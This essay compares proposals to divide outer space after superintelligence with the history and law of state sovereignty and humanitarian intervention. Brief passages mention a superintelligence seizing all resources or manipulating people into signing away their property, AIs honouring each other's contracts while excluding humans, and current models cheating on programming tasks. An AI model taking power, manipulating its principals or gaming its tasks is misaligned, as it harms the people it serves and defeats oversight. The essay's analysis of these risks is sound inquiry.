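# State sovereignty as a shelter for atrocity, and what it implies for dividing an AI-era future

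## What would it mean to divide the future, and why compare the shares with states?

Proposals to divide the future would split the resources of outer space among many owners once superintelligent AI has made those resources usable. Superintelligent AI is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Each owner would get a portion of space, perhaps one or more galaxies, and would run it by their own values, with few or no limits on what happened inside. A share is one such portion, and its holder is the person, group, state or AI that controls it.

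States already divide the Earth in a similar way. Each government has authority over a territory and the people in it, and other governments have a general duty to stay out. That arrangement has more than once sheltered governments that were killing or enslaving the people they ruled. Since there are no galaxies with a single owner to study, several centuries of experience with states can offer some evidence of how people would fare inside one.

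### Why there might be so much to divide

The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and people use less than a thousandth of that. Superintelligence could make it possible to collect far more by engineering machines that mine asteroids, build solar collectors, copy themselves and travel to other stars without a crew. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, mentions a billionfold increase in energy from the solar system alone. Other stars would add still more. *Space governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, starts from the idea that almost all of humanity's long-run future could lie beyond Earth.

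Resources on that scale could also go to whoever arrives first. The Forethought essay warns that a single country or company could grab unowned resources in the solar system, turning a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly argues that the owner of a Dyson swarm, a vast array of energy collectors around a star, would outweigh Earth's whole economy. Preventing that outcome is one reason to agree in advance to divide the resources among many holders.

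Another reason to divide the future is that people disagree about what a good one would contain, and space may be large enough that they don't have to agree. A commenter on one such plan objected to handing much of the universe to religious or secular fanatics. A defender replied that people used to fight constant wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals. But the early settlements of Europe's religious wars, in which rulers agreed to tolerate each other, did not guarantee toleration for their subjects. These settlements let rulers fix the faith of their own territories, and a subject of the wrong faith could still suffer for it.

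### Two schemes

That discussion was about *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. People then settle the stars, and an epilogue and a supplement on space governance sketch who gets what.

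Everyone receives a claim on space resources. One commenter on *AI 2040* put the expected size of a claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Since that region holds very roughly twenty billion times the matter of the Milky Way, each person would own the equivalent of about two Milky Ways. People may keep their claims or trade them for assets on Earth, so a rich buyer could assemble a much larger holding. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and a staged release of the resources, with a tenth available at once, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. A few rules would bind every holder, including bans on slavery and torture.

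It is uncertain how many people would sell their claims. The same commenter doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy out more than a small minority, given how much new capital the claims would create. If so, the universe ends up with billions of holders. Otherwise, it could end up with a few very large ones, and each holder's conduct would matter far more.

These details are tentative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says the team kept the space material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. Replying to comments, one of the scenario's writers added that the details were meant to make the picture concrete, and that by that stage people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs.

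*Stratified Utopia*, an essay of October 2025, divides the future by values instead of persons. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or enjoying a weekend party, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. Modest resources can satisfy mundane values, which concern the near future and familiar physical places. Exotic values can always be advanced with more resources, apply equally to all times, and can be pursued in simulated worlds in distant galaxies. The essay therefore gives the region around Earth to mundane values and the rest to exotic ones, in nested shells. The innermost shell is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. The next shells hold people with redesigned bodies, then virtual worlds, then minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. The outermost holds matter arranged to produce as much value as possible,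 perhaps with nobody there to experience it.

Suppose the exotic side values space in strict proportion to its quantity, while the mundane side is 99 percent satisfied with the nearest 1 percent. If the exotic side takes the other 99 percent, both sides are 99 percent satisfied. An even split would leave the mundane side fully satisfied and the exotic side only 50 percent satisfied. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation that selects the division with the highest product of the parties' gains, favors the lopsided split, because its product is about 0.98 and the even split's is about 0.5. A market would tend toward the same split, because people with mundane tastes would sell distant galaxies they had no use for. Free trade in the claims of *AI 2040* might therefore produce something close to a stratified universe without anyone planning it.

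However, the calculation counts only the satisfaction of the negotiating parties. Minds that will live in the outer galaxies matter to it only if one of those parties cares about them. An appendix to the essay proposes firewalls that would weaken their position further by stopping information from flowing from the more exotic regions to the more mundane ones. People near Earth would keep a familiar world but know less about what was happening elsewhere.

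The author gives something like this outcome only about a 5 percent chance. Among other things, mundane values would have to stay modest after people had talked at length with superintelligent advisers, and the division would have to last. Binding agreements could make it last, as could defence dominance, a condition in which territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. The essay also describes a "stratified dystopia" with the same geography, in which simulated hells fill the middle shells and pure suffering fills the outermost.

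### Would anyone's property survive?

In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), published six months before *AI 2040*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argues against the belief that stock in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Property, he argues, lasts only as long as some power upholds it. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, and would see human title deeds as mere "entries in government databases". Lermen expects it to keep the universe rather than hand it to humans. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. He also does not think that successful alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what people intend, would protect today's owners, because an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution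 of wealth existed when it arrived.

The first reply to the essay, apparently by Alexander, disputes that last step. It concedes that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But companies now train their models to follow a written specification, and the reply supposes that this method might keep working. The specification would still tell the AI to serve its users and obey national law. Anyone who wanted to rewrite it to favour one man would have to get the change past the company's alignment team, its shareholders and the government. Many of the people in charge would be rich and attached to the existing order, and no one would have time to replace that order during the transition, so money could keep its value.

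Others in the discussion were unpersuaded. One pointed out that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not absorbed the rules they trained on. Another asked whether a whole company might turn its AI against the rest of the world even if its chief executive could not do so alone. The reply does show a narrow route by which property could carry over, but its author defends it only as one of many possible scenarios.

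Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, instead proposes giving AIs property of their own. An AI that owned property would want the property system to last, and would hesitate to rob humans for fear that robbery would become normal and it might be next. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, likewise argue that rights to hold property, make contracts and sue would lower the risk of conflict between AIs and humans. Lermen's essay anticipates part of this argument. He writes that AIs might well respect one another's property and still leave humans out of the agreement, much as humans make contracts to which dogs are not parties. They disagree about whether AIs could take humans' property without alarming other AIs, and no one has evidence on that yet.

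The comparison with states depends little on whether today's shareholders keep their wealth. If governments or aligned AIs divided the future from scratch, the same question would arise about the people inside each share. It would go away only if the future had no separate shares, for instance because a single AI took everything.

### The argument from sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's recognised authority over its territory and population, free from any higher ruler. Its companion is non-intervention, the rule that states may not use force or coercion in matters that belong to another state. The worst things that governments have done behind these protections fall mostly under four headings, which diplomats group together as atrocity crimes:

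- Genocide is killing, or certain other grave acts, with the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part.
- War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict, such as murdering prisoners or deliberately attacking civilians.
- Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement and torture, when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.
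- Ethnic cleansing is the removal of a group from a territory by force or terror. It has no treaty definition of its own, and much of it also falls under the other headings.

Sovereignty gave rulers control over people whom outsiders could reach only by breaking a rule and running a large risk, if at all. An autonomous share would give its holder the same kind of control over the share's inhabitants, meaning all beings there who can be harmed, whether human, animal or digital. So the record of sovereignty is evidence about how often people with such control abuse it, what restrains them, and what outsiders do when they learn of the abuse.

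Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) draws a version of this parallel, likening a galaxy of self-governing star systems to the anarchy between nation states. It warns that under defence dominance, the rest of the universe may be powerless to stop a ruler who creates suffering on an astronomical scale. It adds that with billions of galaxies, some such ruler is a statistical inevitability. Similar arithmetic applies to a division among people. If one holder in a million were cruel, eight billion holders would include eight thousand cruel ones, each with a couple of galaxies. The claim of inevitability assumes that holders go wrong more or less independently. If they all relied on the same well-made AI advisers, it might be that none of them would be cruel, or that all of them would.

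The argument would be weaker if governments had killed just as freely where outsiders had every right to step in. Indifference or military weakness would then explain the record better than sovereignty does. The holders of shares might also have different motives from past rulers. Rulers have often killed for land, for forced labour or out of fear of rebellion, and a holder with two galaxies and a robot workforce may have none of these reasons, though abundance does not remove cruelty or fanaticism. And if outsiders could see into every share and act there at once, holders would not have the kind of sovereignty that shelters atrocity. Distance would make such oversight harder, since news from the Andromeda galaxy takes more than two million years to arrive.

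Dividing the future into shares should also be compared with giving all of it to one ruler. Atrocities by sovereign governments do not show that one government over everyone would have behaved better, and the victims of a single bad ruler would have no outside world to appeal to. These atrocities may be a reason not to leave the holders of shares entirely alone, but they do not support giving the universe to one of them.

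### The abusive holder

The hardest case for these schemes involves digital minds, which run on computers and might have experiences that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that suitably built AI could be conscious, and work out how its circumstances would differ from those of humans. Anyone with the hardware could copy such a mind exactly, or delete it and replace it with a newer one. It could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a person, so it might live thousands of years in one calendar year. It might also feel misery outside the range of human experience.

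A holder could receive a distant galaxy, fill it with computers and create billions of digital minds in order to torment them. The minds could run fast enough that each would live through a thousand years of torment for every year that passes outside. The holder could do this while sending no probes into anyone else's territory, keeping every contract and paying every debt, and the neighbours would lose nothing. The minds would own nothing and would have had no part in the original division. They would exist only because the holder made them, on hardware the holder owns.

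This holder has broken no rule if the system protects only property. Even if the system also bans torture, as *AI 2040* would, someone still has to discover the offence and be able to act on it.

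## Did sovereignty ever let rulers do as they liked with their subjects?

Many textbooks date the sovereign state to 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, which had drawn France, Sweden and other outside powers into Germany. On this account, the treaties made each ruler supreme at home and required other rulers not to interfere. Clive Parry cited this conventional date as his reason for starting his large collection of historical treaties in 1648, according to *The non-Westphalian peace* (Oxford University Press, 2014).

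The treaties of 1648 gave some subjects new rights against their rulers, and allowed foreign powers to intervene when a ruler ignored those rights. A general ban on intervention came much later, mostly in the twentieth century. This history conflicts with the account, which implies that rulers could legally treat their subjects as they liked for more than three centuries.

### What Augsburg and Westphalia settled

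Both settlements concerned the Holy Roman Empire, which consisted of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and cities in central Europe under an elected emperor. After decades of conflict over the Reformation, its rulers agreed to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. Catholic and Lutheran princes promised not to make war on each other over religion, and each could choose which of the two faiths his territory would follow. In 1586 a law professor summarised this right as *cuius regio, eius religio*, roughly "whose realm, his religion", according to the encyclopaedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*.

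Subjects who disagreed with their ruler's religion could sell their property and move away with their families after paying the customary dues, though serfs also needed their lord's permission (German History Intersections, *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*). Another clause barred a prince from protecting another prince's subjects in religious disputes (German History in Documents and Images, *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*). That is close to the rule people now associate with Westphalia, but the negotiators of 1648 made a large exception to it.

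The Peace of Westphalia, two treaties signed on the same day at Osnabrück and Münster, limited princes' power over some subjects of other faiths. Princes could still choose an official religion, but the Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) lists several protections for people who did not share it. Under the Osnabrück treaty, in the translation on German History in Documents and Images, Lutherans who had practised their faith under a Catholic prince at any time in 1624 could continue even if the prince objected. Lutherans and Catholics who lacked such a right could worship at home, attend services nearby and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. Their ruler could not exclude them from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. Calvinists also gained legal recognition, but the treaty left every other faith unprotected.

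It is less clear whether a prince could still expel dissenters. The archive's editors write that the treaty ended his right to make subjects choose between conforming and leaving. But the historian Patrick Milton writes in *The Peace of Westphalia in International Law and Politics* (2019) that princes could still expel people whose religion had no local footing at the start of 1624. The treaty's wording favours Milton, since one clause provides for the property of dissenters whose lord orders them to emigrate. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered roughly 20,000 Protestants to leave. Milton counts such expulsions as legal, though they caused outrage across Europe.

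The guarantee clause contradicts the textbook story most. Every party to the peace had to defend all of its articles against anyone who broke them, whatever their religion. An injured party first had to try peaceful means, and if these failed for three years, the others had to come to its aid. As parties, France and Sweden gained a legal right to intervene in the Empire on behalf of another ruler's subjects. According to Milton, no earlier treaty had created such a right.

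But the guarantee that let France act in Germany gave nobody a matching right to act in France. When Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, the treaties of Westphalia gave them no protector. Louis also exploited the guarantee abroad. The philosopher Leibniz, who supported it, complained that France used it as a pretext to make itself the arbiter of German disputes.

### Courts above the princes

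Subjects in the Empire could also sue their rulers. An imperial law of 1495 had outlawed private feuds and sent disputes to court. Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780* (2022) examines cases that came before the Reichshofrat, the emperor's court in Vienna. Its judges tried mediation first. If that failed, the emperor could commission neighbouring princes to enforce a judgment inside the offender's territory. In a review of the book, Close (2024) notes that commissioners were usually sent to reform the local government, though they sometimes brought troops.

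Duke Karl Leopold, who came to power in the Baltic duchy of Mecklenburg-Schwerin in 1713, taxed his nobles without their consent to pay for a larger army and pressed the city of Rostock to surrender its privileges. He also married a niece of Peter the Great and let Russian troops into the duchy. The nobles appealed to Emperor Charles VI in Vienna, who commissioned two neighbouring rulers to act. One was the elector of Hanover, who was also King George I of Great Britain. Their troops, about 12,000 in all, occupied the duchy in 1719.

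Commissioners then administered it from Rostock until 1733, according to the catalogue of their files on Archivportal-D, a German archives portal. One file, listed as *Rechtsstreit zwischen dem Schweineschneider Johann Heinrich Kniep in Güstrow*, concerns a pig gelder's dispute with a local guild over his admission and his mother's burial. The file runs to 1727 and includes an order from the emperor to George I to enforce the man's claims.

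Karl Leopold refused to give way. By 1722 the judges in Vienna were arguing that he had violated natural law by breaking his predecessors' agreements with their subjects, and in 1728 they suspended him and named his brother as administrator. This annoyed princes inside and outside the Empire, according to Michael Ignaz Schmidt's *Neuere Geschichte der Deutschen* (printed in 1810). The duke tried to retake his duchy by force in 1733 and failed. Hanover kept several of the duchy's districts until 1768 as security for the cost of the occupation.

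The case shows that a German prince could lose his government for mistreating his subjects. But the leading complainants were nobles with money and lawyers, and the duke's offences fell far short of atrocity. Enforcement was also unreliable. In the tiny principality of Nassau-Siegen, almost everyone agreed that a violent ruler had to be stopped, yet the intervening powers quarrelled over jurisdiction and the process took years. The emperor could do much as he liked in the smallest territories, but he had to bargain with powerful neighbours in larger ones and could do very little against the strongest princes. In 1757 the Empire sent an army against Frederick II of Prussia, who had invaded Saxony, and Frederick routed it and its French allies at Rossbach.

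The motives of those who intervened were mixed too. Milton argues that concern for foreign subjects was often sincere, though usually accompanied by strategic interest. His evidence is that rulers gave much the same reasons in private letters as in public. Kampmann, Katz and Wenzel (2021), in *Recht zur Intervention*, add that rulers could regard protection as a duty, because a king who abandoned people under his protection lost his reputation. Rulers mostly felt such duties towards allies and people of their own faith, so help did not necessarily go where it was most needed.

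### Where the "Westphalian" story came from

Osiander (2001), in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, argues that scholars of international relations compare the present with a past that is "largely imaginary". He attributes this to a preoccupation with sovereignty in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The German princes had run their own territories long before 1648, and afterwards they were still bound by imperial law.

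Stephen Krasner makes a broader complaint in *Rethinking the Sovereign State Model* (2001). He accepts that the model of exclusive authority within borders is simple and elegant, and that policymakers and theorists rely on it, but he argues that it never described how states behaved. Rulers signed away parts of their authority by treaty, and strong states imposed terms on weak ones whenever it suited them. Elsewhere he calls this "organised hypocrisy", meaning that governments profess the rule and regularly break it.

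Luke Glanville finds in *The Antecedents of "Sovereignty as Responsibility"* (2011) that theorists attached duties to sovereignty from the start, and that a firm right to be left alone is a twentieth-century addition. Glanville is writing about the rule and Krasner about whether states obeyed it, so both can be correct. A ruler might have had recognised duties that nobody enforced, and later a recognised immunity that stronger states ignored.

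Historians also disagree about the age of the myth. Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, traces it to an article that the lawyer Leo Gross published in 1948. Sebastian Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, finds that the term "Westphalian system" took on its present meaning, centred on non-intervention, only from the late 1960s. Milton finds versions of the story long before the modern label, among writers such as Leibniz who treated the peace as a charter for princely power.

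The older view was also partly right. The Osnabrück treaty confirmed the princes in their territorial rights and barred others from disturbing them "under any pretext whatsoever". It let them make alliances with foreign powers, as long as these did not threaten the emperor or the Empire. In 1761 the jurist Friedrich Karl von Moser, a critic of despotic princes, called the peace a foundation of their greatness and of their subjects' misfortune. Outside the Empire, the kings of France and Spain had no court above them, so their subjects could hope for a foreign army but could not ask a judge to send one.

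### How the rule hardened

Legal theorists moved towards non-intervention before governments did. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625, held that subjects could not lawfully resist their ruler, and concluded that a foreign sovereign could act for them against extreme abuse. Samuel Pufendorf, who had grown up during the Thirty Years' War, allowed intervention only if the victims asked for help and their own laws gave them a right to resist. He became less strict after 1685 and argued that French Protestants had a legal right to toleration that outsiders could defend.

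The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel went further in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He described a world of equal and independent states, none of which could judge how another governed. But outsiders could help a people already in revolt against an unbearable tyranny, or take a side in a civil war that had split a state in two. His example was William of Orange, who crossed from the Netherlands to depose James II of England in 1688. The political theorist Jennifer Pitts suggests calling this model "Vattelian", since it fits the textbook account of 1648 far better than the treaties do.

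*Men, Monsters and the History of Mankind in Law of Nations* (Piirimäe, 2019) shows that the protection Vattel extended to a people depended on its way of life. Vattel condemned the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, and denied that Europeans had the right to invade other nations to civilise them. But he thought that hunters and herders did not own land they left uncultivated, so Europeans did no wrong by settling such land in North America.

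European lawyers in the nineteenth century turned such distinctions into a general hierarchy. In 1883 James Lorimer, a Scottish professor of law, sorted humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, and reserved full recognition for the first group. In China and the Ottoman Empire, Europeans answered to their own consuls instead of local judges. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, the powers agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, and no African government took part. Several of them sent forces into Ottoman territory to protect Christians but accepted no comparable interference in their own colonies. Sovereignty therefore gave colonised peoples no protection from conquest, and it let their conquerors treat their own conduct in the colonies as an internal matter.

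Much of the pressure for a universal rule against intervention came from weaker states. European and US forces had repeatedly landed in Latin American countries, often over unpaid debts. In the Montevideo Convention of 1933, Latin American governments secured a rule that no state may intervene in another's affairs, which the United States signed with reservations. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule at the time. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a people's supposed lack of preparation was no excuse for delaying its independence. By 1970 the UN had 127 members, up from 51 at its founding, and many of the new governments valued non-intervention as a defence against their former rulers. The moral case for the rule draws heavily on this experience of intervention and colonial rule.

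### What the law says now

The modern law starts with three paragraphs of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945:

- Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. A small state has the same legal standing as a large one.
- Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes.
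- Article 2(7) keeps the UN itself out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. It makes an exception for enforcement by the Security Council, the UN body with authority over peace and security.

States may still use force in self-defence, or with the UN Security Council's authorisation once it has found a threat to international peace. The Council can treat killing inside one country as such a threat, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

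Article 2(7) restrains only the UN, so governments set out their duties to each other in the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. It bars states from intervening in each other's affairs "for any reason whatever", including by economic coercion or by arming rebels. General Assembly declarations do not bind states as treaties do, but the International Court of Justice, which decides legal disputes between states, later treated this one as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

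In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled on whether the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua. The United States had armed the Contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It said it was defending El Salvador and other neighbours, and stopped taking part in the case after the judges accepted jurisdiction. The judges rejected the self-defence argument by twelve votes to three. They defined unlawful intervention as coercing a state over choices it is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Criticism does not meet that test, and neither does strictly humanitarian aid given without discrimination.

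The US Congress had also accused Nicaragua of violating human rights. The judges replied that force was not an appropriate way to monitor or ensure respect for those rights, and that mining ports and training rebels could not protect them. This is the court's clearest statement against using force in the name of human rights. But the United States had never claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, and the judges were not asked how to stop a genocide. Some lawyers therefore think it is still an open question whether force is lawful in the worst cases.

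Those lawyers also point to the wording of Article 2(4). They argue that an army that stops a massacre and goes home takes no territory and ends no state's independence. The drafting history counts against this argument, because smaller states, led by Australia, had the references to territory and independence added in 1945 to strengthen the ban. The 1986 judgment does not support a humanitarian exception either. Britain has argued for one in extreme cases, but most governments reject it, and the Responsibility to Protect, the UN commitment of 2005, did not create one.

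None of this gives a government a right to abuse its people. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, advised that the extent of domestic jurisdiction depends on what states have promised each other. For a long time they had promised very little, so international law allowed the slave trade into the nineteenth century and, before 1945, seldom covered how a government treated its own citizens. Since then, states have made treaties against genocide, slavery and torture. The Genocide Convention of 1948 applies in peace and war, and makes rulers punishable like anyone else.

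International law protects a state's territory and its freedom to choose its own institutions, but that freedom has never included genocide. A government that exterminates part of its population therefore breaks international law. On the prevailing view, a neighbour that invades without the Security Council's approval also breaks it, even if its only aim is to stop the killing.

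## What is the case for leaving sovereign governments alone?

Defenders of non-intervention accept that the rule sometimes protects murderers. They argue that a looser rule would be worse, because it would cause more wars, take political decisions away from the people who have to live with them, give powerful states an excuse to attack weak ones, and let outsiders impose their own mistakes. Most make an exception for the worst cases, though they disagree about how bad a case must be to qualify.

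### Peace

Anyone can see whether an army has crossed a border, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether a regime is bad enough to invade. If each state could decide this for itself, its neighbours would have to arm against invasions it thought justified as well as those motivated by greed. Two states might also judge the same civil war differently and end up fighting each other. A firm rule against armies crossing borders reduces these dangers but leaves some victims without help.

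Supporters of this argument point to the decline of conquest since 1945. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts "state deaths", in which a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another. Between 1816 and 1945, one occurred every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, found that about four-fifths of territorial wars before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with roughly 30 percent of those between 1946 and 2000.

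The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro worked with 18 students to catalogue the territory that states have taken in military conflicts since 1816. Their article, which appeared as Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, gives these averages:

| | 1816 to 1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | One every 10 months | One every four years |
| Territory taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
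| One state's yearly risk of suffering a conquest | 1.33 percent | 0.17 percent |

Hathaway and Shapiro credit much of the decline in conquest to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. Until then, a conqueror became the legal owner of what it took. Their best evidence is that after 1945 the Allies reversed conquests going back to about 1928, not only those of the war they had just fought. China recovered Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. But *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, an article in the journal *Humanity*, objects that their own data show the area conquered per decade shrinking from around the 1890s, a decline they hide by treating 1816 to 1928 as one period. Nuclear weapons and growing trade also made conquest less attractive, as Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge.

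The political scientist Dan Altman disputes how much conquest declined. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hope that the victim will not fight for it. These seizures have not declined, so Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. His new book draws on 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also doubts that a norm about territory can explain the change.

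If Altman is right, the figures in the table are weaker evidence for the peace argument than they look. Governments might have become more afraid of war for other reasons, and conquest would then have declined as a side effect. There is some more direct evidence that promises about borders help. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory* (Hensel, Allison and Khanani, 2009) found that general guarantees of territorial integrity had reduced territorial conflict over two centuries, mostly through pressure from other states that accepted the norm. However, treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more conflict, perhaps because states sign them when they already expect trouble.

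A larger problem is that nearly all of this evidence concerns conquest, and an army can stop a massacre without keeping any land. Noema's *The New Politics Of Territorial Expansion* lists US interventions from Lebanon in 1982 to Libya in 2011, and Soviet ones in Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, none of which aimed at territorial expansion. Conquest stayed rare while these interventions took place, so states could perhaps permit rescues and still forbid annexation.

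Defenders of the rule can reply that an invasion without annexation is still a war, and that each one makes the next easier to excuse. The second claim is hard to test. Recent threats to the ban on force have come mainly from territorial ambition. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites Russia's seizures in Ukraine, China's bases in the South China Sea, and President Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) also focuses on Trump's territorial threats when it warns that the norm may be collapsing.

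Peace between governments can also make life worse for the people under them. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. She adds that neighbours who could no longer annex a weak state sometimes prolonged its civil war instead, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. Europe's empires likewise did not fight one another over colonial territory between 1815 and 1914, but this peace did little to help the people they colonised.

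### Self-determination

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that free government lasts only where people have won it for themselves. During a long struggle they grow attached to what they are fighting for and learn to put their country's interest above their own. People freed by foreign soldiers have had no such training, so their new government will either fall or need the foreigners to stay.

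West Germany and Japan are difficult cases for Mill because both became lasting democracies under foreign occupation, though both had held elections before. His argument also seems to imply that people are at fault for losing to a better-armed ruler. Mill partly answered this objection by allowing outsiders to counter a foreign power's help to the ruler. He thought Britain would have been right to oppose Russia in 1849, when Russian troops crushed Hungary's revolt against Austria.

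The American philosopher Michael Walzer gave a different version in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and defended it in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). He thinks foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits its people. They should therefore presume that the two "fit", and that citizens would resist an invasion. The citizens themselves need not presume this, and may rebel or put up with a bad government because they expect a revolt to fail or feel some loyalty to its leaders. Walzer thinks that choice belongs to them, and that even a well-meaning invader takes it away.

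Walzer drops the presumption in three situations:

- A nation within a larger state is in active revolt and wants its independence. Foreigners may help it.
- One foreign power has already joined a civil war. Others may then support the opposing side.
- A government is massacring or enslaving its own people. Foreigners should then assume that there is no fit at all. In 1980 Walzer added the expulsion of very large numbers of people.

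Four philosophers objected that this protected tyrants. Gerald Doppelt complained that it put the rights of existing states above the rights of individuals. He asked why a civil war won by the stronger army should count as self-determination. Richard Wasserstrom pointed out that a modern state can control its citizens without their consent. He also doubted that an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrant could take away rights that the tyrant's subjects had already lost to him. David Luban proposed that a war is just if it is a proportionate defense of "socially basic" human rights, meaning security and subsistence. Charles Beitz argued that states depend on each other too much for anyone to treat their politics as self-contained.

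Walzer replied to Doppelt that soldiers and police officers come from local families and villages, and will not fight for long unless the regime has some support. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978, and Luban thought a foreign army should have rescued them. Walzer answered that a rescue would have let them skip the bargaining they did before trying again in 1979, when they broadened their coalition and had to make fairly explicit promises about how they would govern. He also argued that local politics still mattered despite interdependence, because revolutions in Cuba and Iran had changed those countries more than any foreign decision short of invasion could have.

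Walzer added a thought experiment in which Algeria has an authoritarian religious government with deep local roots, and Sweden has a chemical that, if put in the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Nobody would die, and Algerians would enjoy more rights. Walzer is certain that Sweden should not use it, since Algerians value their own religion and politics. But the chemical also rewrites everyone's mind, and that alone might explain why using it seems wrong. A foreign force that opened a political prison would not change the prisoners' beliefs.

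His reply about soldiers and villages also leaves a gap, because it may show that a regime has supporters without showing that the people it persecutes are among them. A government can suit the majority while it torments a minority. Walzer allows force if the government massacres, enslaves or expels that minority, but generally not if it imprisons and tortures dissidents for decades. In those cases he still allows outsiders to argue against the repression, and he does not rule out all diplomatic and economic pressure. In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), Beitz identifies collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's view. Critics ask how much that value is worth to people who have no say in the collective.

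### Pretexts for war

By the end of the nineteenth century, most writers on international law accepted a right of humanitarian intervention, and governments had often cited humanitarian reasons for sending troops abroad. In 1963 the British lawyer Ian Brownlie reviewed these interventions and found no genuinely humanitarian case, except possibly the French expedition to Ottoman Syria in 1860, which followed massacres of Christians there. Milton is less cynical about the rulers of earlier centuries.

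Italy's invasion of Ethiopia shows how badly such an appeal can mislead. In September 1935 Mussolini's government gave the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, a memorandum accusing Ethiopia of tolerating slavery and breaking the promises it had made on joining the League. Italy argued that such a state did not deserve equal membership. Italian troops invaded in October, and within two weeks their commander proclaimed the end of slavery in the northern province of Tigray. The charge was largely true, because slavery was widespread and the emperor's reforms had been slow. But Italy wanted an empire. Its air force used mustard gas, it annexed the country in 1936, and its soldiers and settlers killed thousands of civilians in Addis Ababa after an attempt on the viceroy's life in 1937. Walzer wrote in 1980 that he knew of no case in which enslavement had served even as a pretext for intervention,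 but Italy had used it as one in Ethiopia.

A harder case to judge came in July 2025, when fighting broke out in Suwayda, a province in southern Syria populated mostly by Druze, a small religious minority. Syrian government forces entered the province, and some of them murdered Druze civilians. Israel bombed the troops and then the defence ministry in Damascus. Its leaders said they wanted to keep the area near Israel's border demilitarised and to protect the Druze, citing their ties to Israel's own Druze citizens. Israel had wanted Syrian forces out of the border area for months, but the killings were real, and Israeli Druze, many of whom serve in the army, were demanding action. An outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive counted, and the Israeli government may not have needed to decide, since both favoured the strikes.

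Critics of the pretext argument reply that a government that wants war will find an excuse whatever the law says about humanitarian intervention. Events in Iran support this reply. In January 2026, while Iranian security forces were killing protesters, Trump promised that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue. By March the two countries were at war. Yet the United States sent the Security Council an "Article 51" letter, the form governments use to report self-defence. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, argues that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. Governments abuse the right of self-defence, but nobody proposes to abolish it for that reason.

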